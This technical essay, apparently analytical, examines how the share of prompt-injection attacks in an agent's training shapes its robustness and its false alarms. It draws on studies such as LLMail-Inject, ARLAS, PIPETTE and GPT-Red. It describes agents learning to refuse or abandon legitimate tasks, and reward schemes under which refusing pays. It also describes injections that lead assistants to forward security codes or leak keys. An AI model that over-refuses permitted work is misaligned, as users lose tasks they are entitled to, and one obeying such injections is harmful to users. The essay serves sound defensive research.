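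The formula can also be used to work out how heavily a chosen attack share weights misses relative to false alarms. Suppose one real email in 1,000 is an attack, but a developer trains at a 50% share and weights misses and false alarms equally. This reduces the ratio of clean emails to attacks by a factor of 999, which is equivalent to training on the real mix and weighting each miss as heavily as 999 false alarms. At a 75% share, the weight is 2,997.

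Such weights can be reasonable. A leaked security code could do more harm than a thousand unnecessary questions to the user. If misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the rule would make the agent nearly useless against rare attacks. With one attack in 1,000 and a separation of 2, the agent would trust more than 99% of the attacks. A 50% share is therefore not a mistake simply because real attacks are rarer, but it does mean that the developer has set how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, probably without intending to.

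A fixed weighting of missed attacks against false alarms doesn't suit every step, because the stakes vary. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $10 payment only if it is above about 40%. Similarly, an agent should require much more reassurance before sending money to a new account than before opening a link to a restaurant menu, but changing the share of attacks in training moves both cutoffs by the same factor.

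At least for the Bayesian and decision-tree methods that the paper examines, Elkan recommends training on the data as given, estimating a probability for each case, and then applying the costs, rather than handling costs mainly by changing the training mix. Changing the mix alters a Bayesian classifier's estimated base rate but not what it learns about each class. Elkan's approach works only if a probability is available for each case.

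### Why a trained agent has no threshold to reset

A classifier outputs a numerical estimate, and separate code compares it with a threshold to make the decision. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms without retraining.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a public contest in *LLMail-Inject*, in which 839 participants wrote emails designed to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorized message. Several detectors guarded the assistant, including a text classifier and TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a language model's internal activations that outside text has diverted it from its task. When the organizers later replayed the attacks, they set the threshold for both of these detectors at 0.99, which gave no false alarms on their synthetic clean emails. They could not set such a threshold for a third detector, a language model prompted to flag injections. To improve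 it between phases of the contest, they rewrote its prompt.

The same problem arises with an agent as with the prompted model, and it is worse if the agent's suspicion comes from training. An agent outputs words and tool calls, so the developer can tell whether it trusts the verification email only by whether it enters the code. Its weights may encode something like an estimate of how likely the email is to be an attack, but the developer cannot read that estimate and multiply it by a correction factor.

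The probability that the agent assigns to entering the code may look like a substitute. Reinforcement learning tends to destroy the information that the correction would need, however. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent rejects content with evidence $e$. Its expected cost is

$$r\,P(\text{clean} \mid e)\,c_F + (1-r)\,P(\text{attack} \mid e)\,c_M.$$

This cost is a straight line in $r$, so it is lowest when the agent either always rejects or never does. Take two emails that are attacks with probabilities of 60% and 99.99% under a 50% training share. With equal costs, a fully trained agent rejects both every time, so they can't be told apart from its behavior. But if the real share is one in 1,000, the corrected probabilities are 0.15% and 91%, and the agent should trust the first email and reject the second. Real training usually stops before reaching these extremes, and many recipes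 penalize the agent for moving too far from the original model. Rejection rates may therefore still vary somewhat with the probability of an attack, but they would be a poor basis for an exact correction.

Developers have cruder ways to adjust a trained agent. They can tell it in the system prompt that most emails are genuine, but they can't be sure how much a given sentence will change its behavior. They can also put a detector with an adjustable threshold in front of the agent to remove content it would have trusted, but this won't make the agent use a verification email that it has learned to reject. An over-suspicious agent generally needs more training, with a different mix of episodes or a different reward.

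### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with a low false-alarm rate in tests can still raise mostly false alarms in use. Axelsson (2000) showed this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In the paper's example, a small site produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 contain signs of an intrusion.

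Even if the software detects every intrusive record, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only 66% of alarms are real. That share falls only to 58% if the software detects 70% of intrusive records, but it falls to about 2% if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000. When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

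The same arithmetic applies to an agent's inbox. Suppose that one email in 1,000 contains an injection and that the agent rejects 90% of injections and 5% of clean emails. Out of 100,000 emails:

- 100 contain an injection, and the agent rejects 90 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the agent rejects 4,995 of them.

Of the agent's 5,085 rejections, 90 are correct, or about 1.8%. Catching every attack would raise this share to only 2%. For half the rejections to be correct, the agent could reject no more than about 0.09% of clean emails.

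Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore such alarms, and cited studies of power stations and factories in which operators stopped trusting unreliable warnings. An agent that acts on its own suspicion doesn't ignore its alarms, so each false one leaves the user with an unfinished task. If the agent instead hands suspicious steps back to the user, the user is in the security officer's position. Someone who sees about 55 false warnings for every real one will probably start approving the steps without reading the warnings, and may then approve an attack.

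False alarms also accumulate over an episode. If an agent reads ten clean emails to complete a task and has an independent 5% chance of rejecting each one, it rejects at least one in 40% of tasks. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that distrusts one email from a sender will probably distrust the next. The agent also may not need every email it rejects. Still, a benchmark with one or two tool outputs per task can greatly understate the share of longer tasks in which an agent raises a false alarm.

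Some detectors achieve a false alarm rate close to the 5% in these examples. Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned the detectors in their contest to stay below 5% false alarms on an earlier test set and 300 synthetic emails, then ran the detectors on 1,000 real workplace emails from the Enron archive. The Enron emails are longer and messier than the synthetic ones, and many contain ordinary instructions, such as a request to send a report.

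| Detector | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 medium | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 5.7% |
| Prompted language model | 5.0% |
| Any of the four | 10.0% |

Stacking the detectors catches more attacks, but an email then has to pass all of them. The combined false alarm rate of 10.0% is lower than the sum of the separate rates, 14.7%, so the detectors flagged some of the same emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that 10% would be too high in a deployed system without further tuning.

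The text classifier raised no false alarms on 1,000 emails, but this doesn't establish a general advantage. Its true false-alarm rate on similar mail could still be as high as about 0.3%, which at one attack in 1,000 is enough to make most alarms false. The classifier also caught the fewest attacks in the later replay, between 60% and 68% of those from the first phase, while the prompted language model caught 99.4%. The replay used its own thresholds for the classifier and TaskTracker, so their detection rates may not correspond to the false-alarm rates in the table.

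The detectors in the Enron test were placed around a language model, so the test does not directly measure over-suspicion learned in training. But several of the winning attacks were written like routine messages from colleagues, and the organizers conclude that text alone may not distinguish them from genuine requests. In the normal model, the separation between such attacks and genuine emails is small, which is when the attack share should matter most.

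### How common injections are

The assumption of one attack per 1,000 emails is only an example. A published estimate for web pages is much lower. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

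At that rate, if an agent rejected 90% of injected pages and 5% of clean ones, about one in 7,000 of its rejections would be correct.

Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. A search for known phrases misses attacks with unusual wording, and the archive contains little material from behind logins. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) reports that the researchers call their figure a lower bound. An archive also counts each page once, no matter how many agents visit it. Attackers would prefer to plant injections where agents are likely to read them, so the rate per page visited could be higher than the rate per page archived.

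However, many of the injections would never affect an agent like the inbox assistant. About 45% of those in the archive were in HTTP headers, which a browser does not display. Khodayari and colleagues accepted matching headers as injections without inspecting each one. Many of the instructions target programs that copy websites, for example by telling them to return random numbers. When the researchers added injections found through two other search services, only 13 out of 15,387 were attempts to extract data such as a system prompt or a secret.

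Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize pages containing injections, and few of the injections worked. Compliance was at most 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. For attacks of this quality, the share of web pages with a working injection is probably well below 8 per million.

Fewer than half of the search's 27,860 phrase matches in the archive were real injections. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. In a similar scan, described in *AI threats in the wild*, Google (2026) also found that most of the initial matches were harmless. Some site owners had written instructions to help AI systems summarize their pages properly, which Google counts as benign. An agent trained to treat every instruction addressed to an AI as an attack would reject these too.

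Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no rate per page. If the rate found by Khodayari and colleagues grew that fast every quarter, it would roughly triple in a year, to only about 24 pages per million.

There appears to be no published rate of injection attacks in live email. Microsoft (2026) describes searching customers' email for invisible characters that can hide instructions from a human reader. Matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026, but the search had found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past spam filters. TechInformed reports that the security company Proofpoint found hidden injection text in a phishing email disguised as a Gmail password notice. This shows that such emails exist, but not how many there are.

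Email filters also change the relevant rate, which is the share of attacks among the messages that reach the agent. Microsoft's email security service now classifies messages it identifies as prompt injections as phishing, and Microsoft says it quarantines high-confidence threats before AI systems can process them. An agent behind such a filter will receive fewer injections than the mail server does, and those it receives will be the ones the filter could not distinguish from ordinary mail.

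## Why rare attacks give a weak training signal

If a developer set the share of attacked training episodes to match a real rate of one in 1,000, only about one in four batches of 256 tasks would contain an attack. Group-relative training makes the shortage worse because many of the attacks that do appear have no effect on the agent.

### From eight attempts to one update

Suppose the assistant from the inbox example attempts the same attacked task eight times. It earns a reward of 1 if it changes the password without forwarding the code, and 0 otherwise. Seven attempts succeed, and in the eighth the assistant forwards the code. The training software then takes four steps:

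1. It averages the eight rewards, which gives 0.875.
2. It subtracts that mean from each reward, leaving +0.125 for a success and −0.875 for the failure.
3. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.331. Each success now has an advantage of +0.38 and the failure has −2.65.
4. It makes the actions in each attempt more or less likely, in proportion to the attempt's advantage.

The single failure weighs seven times as much as each success, so the update makes the assistant less likely to forward the code. With four successes and four failures, each success would have an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

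If all eight attempts resist the attack, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if the assistant forwards the code all eight times, because no attempt is better than the others. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks like these zero-variance prompts. They can be common. Hashmi and colleagues counted uniform rewards in 178 of 300 groups during one update on clean tasks. A uniform group can still change the model slightly if the recipe penalizes distance from the original model, but that penalty carries no information about attacks.

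This problem is smaller in supervised fine-tuning, because an attacked example adds to the loss whether or not the model would have obeyed the injection. The loss still shrinks as the right answer becomes more probable.

A group with only one failure does produce an update, but a noisy one. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) works this out for the mirror case, in which successes are rare. The update contrasts the average successful attempt with the average failed one. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the variance of that contrast is

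$$\frac{\Sigma_1}{k} + \frac{\Sigma_0}{G-k},$$

apart from a scale factor, where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the variances among successful and failed attempts. With a single failure, $G-k$ is 1 and the second term gets no averaging. Whatever else was peculiar to that attempt, such as an odd search query, enters the update along with the mistake that mattered.

### How many attacked groups are informative

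Let a batch contain $B$ groups of $G$ attempts, with an attack share of $\pi$, and let $a$ be the chance that an attack works in any one attempt. Assume that attempts are independent and that the agent always completes the task unless the attack works. The attack then works in all $G$ attempts with probability $a^G$ and in none with probability $(1-a)^G$. In every other case the rewards differ and the group is informative, so the expected number of informative attacked groups is

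$$N = B\,\pi\,\big(1 - a^G - (1-a)^G\big).$$

The table applies this to 256 groups of eight attempts.

| Chance that an attack works | Attacked groups that are informative | Number at a 5% share | Number at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 8% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 34% | 4 | 43 |
| 20% | 83% | 11 | 107 |
| 50% | 99% | 13 | 127 |
| 95% | 34% | 4 | 43 |

A fixed share of attacked episodes therefore yields less signal as the defender improves. At a 50% share, the number of informative groups falls from 43 to 10 when the defender cuts the attacker's success rate from 5% to 1%.

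When $a$ is small, $N$ is close to $BG\pi a$, the number of attempts in the batch in which an attack works. Doubling the share then raises $N$ about as much as doubling the attacker's success rate. A developer starting at a 5% share could make up for the same fall in attack success by raising the share to about 22%, but one starting at 50% could not make up for it, because even a batch made up entirely of attacked tasks would give only 20 informative groups. Making attacks stronger also stops helping much once they work in about a third of attempts, and attacks that nearly always work are as uninformative as those that nearly always fail.

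The formula overestimates the share of attacked groups that are informative because it treats all attacks as equally strong. Suppose the average success rate is 5% because one attack in ten works half the time and the other nine never work. Then only about 10% of attacked groups are informative, instead of the 34% the formula predicts.

Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to attacks. If the defender completes 80% of tasks when no attack works, and attacks work 1% of the time, about 84% of attacked groups will have mixed rewards, but only 8% will contain a working attack. A developer who monitors uniform groups could therefore see a training run that looks healthy while the agent learns very little about injections. The agent may still gain some resistance from general practice. After one round of training on clean tasks alone, Hashmi and colleagues' agent completed 54.74% of tasks under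 attack, up from 48.07%.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Suppose the agent wrongly abandons a clean task in 5% of attempts and otherwise completes it. At a 50% attack share, about 43 clean groups per batch will contain both outcomes, and training on those groups discourages false alarms. At a 90% share, only about 9 clean groups will contain both. A higher share can therefore make an agent more suspicious during training, because with fewer clean groups, false alarms have to become more frequent before they produce as many corrections as missed attacks do.

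### The effective attack share

An injection can affect the defender only if the attacker places it, the environment displays it, the agent reaches it and it is strong enough to change what the agent does. The effective attack share is the planned share multiplied by the chance of each:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \pi \times P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{rendered} \mid \text{placed}) \times P(\text{reached} \mid \text{rendered}) \times P(\text{works} \mid \text{reached})$$

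With a planned share of 50% and chances of 80%, 75%, 90% and 10%, the effective share is 2.7%.

Hashmi and colleagues measured some of these steps when they evaluated their agents. The agents browse pages generated by a language model, which may soften or omit an injection that the attacker requests. Kimi-K3, an attacker not used in training, requested an injection in 95% to 98% of episodes, and the requested text appeared in 72.3% to 80.9% of episodes. If the same happened in training with attacks planned for 50% of episodes, the agent would encounter the requested text in about 36% to 40% of all episodes, whether or not the attack worked.

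However, delivery is hard to measure. For the three attackers from training, the exact text meant to mark the injection appeared in fewer than 0.5% of episodes. Yet the agents completed only 41% to 54% of tasks when one of these attackers requested an injection, compared with 73% to 76% when it did not. Many of the attacks probably appeared on the pages in different wording, although the attackers may also have requested injections more often in harder episodes.

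*GPT-Red* describes a setup that avoids most of these losses. The software inserts the attack at a chosen point in the defender's episode, usually in a tool's response, and resumes the episode from there. The defender always receives the injection, so the main uncertainty is whether it works.

If an injection is missing from every attempt at a task, the group is actually clean and the true $\pi$ is lower than planned. If the injection is in an email that the agent opens in only some attempts, and the agent can finish the task without that email, the attempts where it skips the email will tend to get higher rewards. The update then makes reading less likely, and the agent may learn to avoid email, although the developer wanted it to read email safely.

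### Filtering and oversampling

A simple way to handle uniform groups is to discard them, as *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* does in its training method, ARLAS. Every advantage in these groups is zero, so discarding them mainly saves computation. If the developer replaces them with new groups, each update will contain more signal, but the share of attacked episodes may no longer match the planned share.

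For example, suppose that half the groups are attacked and that the developer plants attacks only in tasks the agent completes reliably. The clean half includes harder tasks that the agent fails 20% of the time. If attacks work 5% of the time, 34% of attacked groups and 83% of clean groups pass the filter, so attacked groups make up 29% of those that remain. If attacks work only 1% of the time, that share falls to 8.5%, even though the developer still plants attacks in half the groups.

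Oversampling attacks directly raises the planned share. At a 1% success rate, going from a 5% to a 50% share increases the number of informative attacked groups from 1 to 10. This requires replacing about 115 clean groups with attacked ones, most of which contain no working attack. The defender trains on many more attacks but learns from few of them, and it has fewer clean groups in which to unlearn false alarms.

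A developer could instead set the share after filtering, by drawing attacked tasks until enough of them give mixed rewards. This keeps the mix of informative groups fixed, but at a 1% success rate it takes about 13 attacked groups to find an informative one.

Choosing injections that already work takes less compute. *PIPETTE* uses a fixed stock of injections, all of which fooled the starting model. This raises $a$ at the start of training without changing $\pi$, but the benefit fades as the defender learns to resist those injections.

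### Replaying old attacks

A defender that trains only against the newest attacks may forget how to resist older ones. ARLAS therefore draws the attacker for each episode at random from all earlier versions, while Hashmi and colleagues reserve 25% of their mixture for attacks from previous rounds. The developer still chooses how many episodes to attack, but replaying older attacks usually makes the average attack weaker, which lowers the effective share of attacked episodes.

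In the ARLAS results on unseen web tasks, the newest attacker succeeded against the final Gemma 3 12B agent 37% of the time. Three earlier versions succeeded 11%, 19% and 25% of the time, so drawing equally from all four would give an average success rate of 23%. By the formula, with eight attempts per group, the fraction of informative groups would fall from 97% with the newest attacker alone to 82% with the equal mix. The loss is modest because the older attacks still worked fairly often.

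The replay also seems to have helped. Averaged over four attackers, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the ARLAS agent and 15% against a version trained without the pool of earlier attackers. The two agents completed almost the same share of tasks.

When an old attack stops working altogether, replaying it only checks whether the agent still resists it. Hashmi and colleagues store the attacked task but not the agent's earlier attempts, and run the task again with the current agent. If the agent has forgotten the defense, the rewards in the group of new attempts become mixed and provide a training signal again. Otherwise, the episode counts toward the planned share of attacked episodes but adds no signal about attacks.

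### Tasks of middling difficulty

The formula gives the most informative groups when the agent succeeds about half the time, so a developer can look for tasks at that level. Hashmi and colleagues reward a task-writing model for producing them. They also multiply each advantage by a factor that depends on the agent's estimated success rate $p$ on the task:

$$f(p) = \max\{0.1,\; 1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|\}$$

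An attacked task that the agent completes 95% of the time gets one tenth of the weight of a task it completes half the time. Weak attacks therefore have very little effect on the update, and clean tasks of medium difficulty can dominate it even if most episodes are attacked. The weighting also doesn't account for why a task has a middling success rate, so an attacked task may get a high weight because the attack is effective or because the task is hard and the attack does nothing.

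Before introducing attacks, Hashmi and colleagues trained their agent for three rounds on clean tasks chosen in this way. Skipping that stage reduced final completion on clean tasks from 81.33% to 76.67%, but completion under attack hardly changed, falling from 57.48% to 57.04%. The two runs used different amounts of computation, and both used the weighting once the attacks began. The comparison therefore suggests that early practice on tasks of medium difficulty made the agent more capable, but not that it strengthened the attack signal.

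### Stronger attackers and denser rewards

Strengthening the attacker raises $a$ without changing the planned share. In the ARLAS experiments, the untrained Gemma attacker succeeded against the untrained agent only 2% of the time. After both models learned from examples produced by larger models, the attacker succeeded 22% of the time. When that attacker was held fixed and the agent trained further, its success rate fell to 11%. But attackers that trained alongside the agent succeeded against the agent from the same round 24%, 31% and 37% of the time after 5, 10 and 15 rounds. At the same planned share, the agent therefore encountered more successful injections late in training than early on.

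*GPT-Red* compares defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that can test its attacks on the defender, and a model that trains with the defender. Defenders trained against the third kind improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The comparison used direct injections, so it is only indirect evidence about agents that read web pages and email. In these experiments, the attacker's success dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another, so the effective share can rise and fall within a single run.

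The attacker can also get too little training signal. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that standard GRPO barely improved an attacker facing a strong defense, because almost all its attempts failed.

A high attack success rate also doesn't guarantee useful training data. *PIPETTE* compares the PISmith attacker with an earlier one, RL-Hammer. During training, PISmith fooled Qwen3-4B at least once on 68.75% of 560 tasks, and RL-Hammer did so on 33.39%. *PIPETTE* then used reinforcement learning to train a separate defender on each attacker's successful injections. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test tasks against the PISmith-trained defender, compared with 27.5% against the RL-Hammer-trained one. The paper's explanation is that both attackers reused a few strategies in different words. When *PIPETTE* rewarded an attacker for finding new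 strategies, the attacker fooled the model on 70.54% of the training tasks, and the strongest unfamiliar attack succeeded on only 20.0% of test tasks against the resulting defender. The sets of injections also differed in size, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

The stronger attacker had no consistent effect on clean tasks either. On Qwen3-4B, the defender trained against PISmith completed six more of the 97 tasks than the one trained against RL-Hammer, but on Llama 3.1 8B it completed four fewer.

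*PIPETTE* also draws a signal from attacks that the defender already resists. For each token the defender writes after receiving an injection, the training software measures how much more probable that token would be under a prompt to ignore the injection than under a prompt to obey it. It adds a limited version of this score to the group-relative advantage. Tokens can then receive different weights even when all attempts resist the injection and earn the same reward.

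Only attacked episodes get this score, which shifts training toward them. On Qwen3-4B, this did not visibly increase false alarms. Adding the score lowered the success rate of one unfamiliar attack from 2.38% to 1.43% and raised benign utility from 60.82% to 64.95%, a gain of four tasks out of 97.

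## How the reward decides whether refusing pays

An agent that faces more attacks, or stronger ones, stands to lose more reward by obeying them. It can learn to ignore the injection and continue the task, or to give up on tasks that look risky. Which one it learns depends largely on how much reward it gets for resisting an attack without finishing the task.

### Two ways to score an attacked episode

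In the attacked version of the inbox task, the assistant can change the password and keep the code private, forward the code, or refuse to continue. If the developer gives a reward of 1 whenever the assistant does not forward the code, refusing earns as much as changing the password and keeping the code private. A stricter reward gives 1 only if the password changes and the code stays private, so refusing earns 0. In clean episodes, both rewards give 1 for changing the password and 0 otherwise.

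The table compares the average rewards of two hypothetical assistants. One completes 80% of tasks when no attack works, and attacks on it work 20% of the time. The other refuses everything.

| Attack share | Trying, paid for not obeying | Refusing, paid for not obeying | Trying, paid for safe completion | Refusing, paid for safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0 |
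| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 |

If the reward is for not obeying, refusing overtakes trying at an attack share of 80%. In general, let $q$ be the chance that the assistant completes a task when no attack works, $a$ the chance that an attack works, and $\pi$ the attack share. Trying earns $\pi(1-a) + (1-\pi)q$ on average and refusing earns $\pi$, so refusing pays when

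$$\pi > \frac{q}{q+a}.$$

Stronger attacks lower this point. If they work 60% of the time, refusing pays at any share above 57%.

If the assistant is rewarded for finishing the task safely, trying earns $q(1-\pi a)$ and refusing earns nothing. Trying is therefore better at every attack share, as long as the assistant has some chance of finishing safely.

Few agents would refuse everything, because they can usually read some of the content first. They can then replace $\pi$ in the formula with their own estimate of how likely the episode is to contain an attack. With the numbers in the table, a reward for not obeying favors refusing any episode that is more than 80% likely to be attacked, and a higher attack share puts more clean episodes above that threshold. An agent that identified attacks perfectly could refuse all the attacked episodes and no others, which would leave its benign utility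 intact but reduce its utility under attack to zero.

Rewarding safe completion doesn't prevent every kind of false alarm. If no training task requires following an instruction in a tool output, an assistant that ignores all such instructions loses no reward in training. It will fail later, when it needs to act on a genuine verification email.

### How the reward changes a single update

Suppose the assistant attempts an attacked task eight times under group-relative training. It finishes safely three times, refuses three times, and forwards the code twice without changing the password. The advantages depend on the reward as follows.

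| Attempt | Paid for not obeying | Paid for safe completion | Two separate rewards, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes safely | +0.58 | +1.29 | +1.87 |
| Refuses | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.20 |
| Forwards the code | −1.73 | −0.77 | −2.51 |

In the first column, the update encourages refusing and finishing equally. In the second, it discourages refusing and forwarding the code equally. The third column comes from scoring resistance and completion separately, converting each score to an advantage within the group, and adding the two with equal weight. The update then discourages refusing slightly and forwarding the code strongly.

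*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate rewards of this kind. The defender gets one reward for not carrying out the attacker's goal and another for completing the user's task. A third reward, with a lower weight, depends on a judge model's rating of the defender's reasoning. When every attempt in a group resists the attack, they all get the same reward for resistance, so that reward has no effect on the update. Refusing then counts against the agent just as it does when only safe completion is rewarded.

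Every example in this reinforcement learning stage contained an attack, and the researchers used clean tasks only to help choose the final model. On the 97 clean AgentDojo tasks, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% before training and 60.8% after, a drop of one task. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 48.5% to 45.4%, a drop of three tasks. The attack success rate, averaged over six attacks that adapt to the defense, fell from 32.1% to 2.9% on Qwen and from 14.2% to 3.8% on Llama.

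The drops in clean performance are small enough to be chance, but some of the failures in clean episodes were false alarms. When He and colleagues inspected failed clean episodes, they found the agent rejecting harmless tool outputs, leaving out values the task required, or stopping partway. They do not count these cases, but they attribute them to rewards that score only the whole episode and suggest also rewarding individual steps that make progress.

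The reasoning reward could be another cause. One of the judge's two checks is whether the agent's planned tool calls follow from the user's request alone, not from any instructions in the tool outputs. An agent that enters a code because of an instruction in an email might fail that check.

Performance on clean tasks appears to depend on parts of the method other than the attack share. Qwen completed 60.8% of clean tasks with the full method, 55.7% with the same source of generated attacks but without the reasoning and the separate rewards, and 44.3% when trained only on fixed attack templates. These results span more than 16 percentage points, although nothing in the comparison suggests that the attack share differed.

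### ARLAS: an injection at every step

ARLAS, a method Google researchers introduced in October 2025 in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, comes close to a direct test of a 100% attack share. The agent performs small web tasks, such as choosing an item from a menu, in at most five steps. It also holds invented private data about the user, including a password. At each step the attacker writes an injection and the software adds it to a random line of the page, so the attack share is 100% of episodes, tool outputs and decisions.

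At the end of each episode, the two models receive these rewards:

| How the episode ends | Agent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes the task | +1 | −1 |
| The agent leaks private data | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The agent loses as much by refusing as by leaking the password. This corresponds to the reward for safe completion in the earlier examples, since replacing 0 with −1 makes no difference to the advantages. The attacker gains nothing by merely making the agent fail, so it has no incentive to sabotage the task. (The paper calls the game zero-sum, but both sides lose when the task fails.)

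The agent first learned by imitating larger models of the same families. These models played through 10,000 episodes against an attacker, and the agent learned from the episodes in which they succeeded. In the fifteen rounds of reinforcement learning that followed, the agent faced a random mix of old and new attackers, while the attacker trained only against the newest agent so that it would keep looking for new weaknesses.

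The results below are for Gemma 3 12B on tasks it had not seen in training. Both columns for attacked episodes use the final, strongest attacker.

| Agent | Success without attacks | Success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38% | 15% | 55% |
| After imitation | 50% | 22% | 53% |
| After 5 rounds | 51% | 25% | 45% |
| After 10 rounds | 54% | 30% | 42% |
| After 15 rounds | 56% | 33% | 37% |

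The agent improved from 38% to 56% on clean pages even though every training episode contained an attack. This doesn't show that encountering attacks during training is harmless, because two-thirds of the gain came from imitating a larger model, and the later rounds also gave the agent practice at web tasks.

A better comparison is with a version trained only to complete tasks. It succeeded on 59% of tasks without attacks, compared with 56% for the full method. The standard error over three training runs was about one point, so the three-point gap is probably real, though three runs are few. Against the strongest attacker, the task-only agent succeeded on 26% of tasks and leaked data in 48% of episodes, while the full method succeeded on 35% and leaked data in 34%.

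The three-point drop might come from false alarms or from less practice at finishing tasks. An episode ends as soon as the agent leaks data, so an agent under constant attack finishes fewer tasks during training. The paper doesn't break down the failures by cause.

Like most AgentDojo tasks, these clean tasks were also unlikely to reveal an agent that ignores legitimate instructions in outside content, because their instructions come from the user. The leak check counts any tool call containing the private data as a leak. That works for these web tasks, which never require the data, but in a task like the inbox example, it would penalize an assistant for entering the verification code where the user wants it.

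The researchers then tested the agents on AgentDojo without further training. They counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it and resisted the injection.

| Gemma 3 12B agent | Attack success rate | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without earlier attackers | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Agent trained against an attacker with fixed weights | 6.5% | 25.7% |
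| Agent trained only to complete tasks | 8.0% | 21.4% |

On the new benchmark, ARLAS beat the untrained model by only about one point on each measure. SPAG, an older adversarial training method for text games that the researchers adapted to agents, did equally well, with an attack success rate of 5.4% and a task success rate of 26.2%. Training only on web tasks made the agent worse on both measures. Constant exposure to attacks evidently did not make the ARLAS agent useless in a new setting, although these figures don't measure its performance on AgentDojo tasks without attacks.

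The results for Qwen3 14B were less clear. On AgentDojo, training lowered the attack success rate from 1.6% to 1.4% and raised task success from 30.2% to 31.2%. On the web tasks, task success against the strongest attacker rose from 30% to 38%, but that attacker's success rate also rose, from 12% against the original model to 17% against the final agent. The standard errors over three training runs are one point for the 12% and two points for the 17%. Security against this attacker may not have worsened, but there is no sign that it improved.

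### GPT-Red: attacks mixed into ordinary training

*GPT-Red* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a much larger system. GPT-Red is an attacker model that learns by playing against a varied group of defenders. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. One round of the game goes as follows:

1. The software selects a task and one of the defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending an API key to an outside address.
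3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft. It eventually submits a final version.
4. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns zero for it.
5. The software inserts an accepted attack, lets the defender continue, scores the outcome and updates both models.

The attacker's reward depends on whether it achieved its goal. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so refusing should not earn the full reward. But OpenAI doesn't give the formula or say how much reward the defender gets if it resists the attack but leaves the task unfinished. If it gets partial credit, refusing could still earn more on average than attempting the task when attacks are strong enough.

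In another part of GPT-Red's training, the attacker plays a user who tries to obtain harmful information, and the defender can earn its reward by refusing or by giving a safe answer. The defenders therefore have to learn to refuse some users while still working for honest users whose web pages and emails contain attacks.

OpenAI does not publish what share of training involved attacks for either GPT-Red or GPT-5.6. It reports only that GPT-5.6 trained on a wide range of capability and safety tasks, including GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red also trained on some ordinary tasks to preserve skills such as following instructions and coding.

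Two details of the training mix could affect false alarms. OpenAI reused its ordinary training tasks, so attacks are less likely to be tied to one kind of work. If only banking tasks contained injections, for example, an agent could learn to distrust banking tasks in general. OpenAI also ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Even if OpenAI published a count of the attacked episodes, the count would therefore be a poor guide to how often an attack worked.

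GPT-5.6 became much harder to attack successfully. In simulated agent tasks from a public red-teaming contest, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded.

There is less evidence on false alarms. The paper says OpenAI's evaluations cover "overrefusal", the refusal of legitimate requests, but gives no results. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* says the company designed targeted over-refusal tasks and that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". The announcement concludes that the model became more robust by resisting malicious instructions, not by refusing legitimate requests or misusing tools.

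That conclusion may be right, but the announcement doesn't give the test scores, the number of tasks or any results for a comparison model trained without the attacks. Readers can't tell how large a change would have to be for OpenAI to notice it, and even a small rise in false alarms matters when real attacks are rare. A test for refusals could also miss an agent that ignores a helpful email or asks for unnecessary confirmation.

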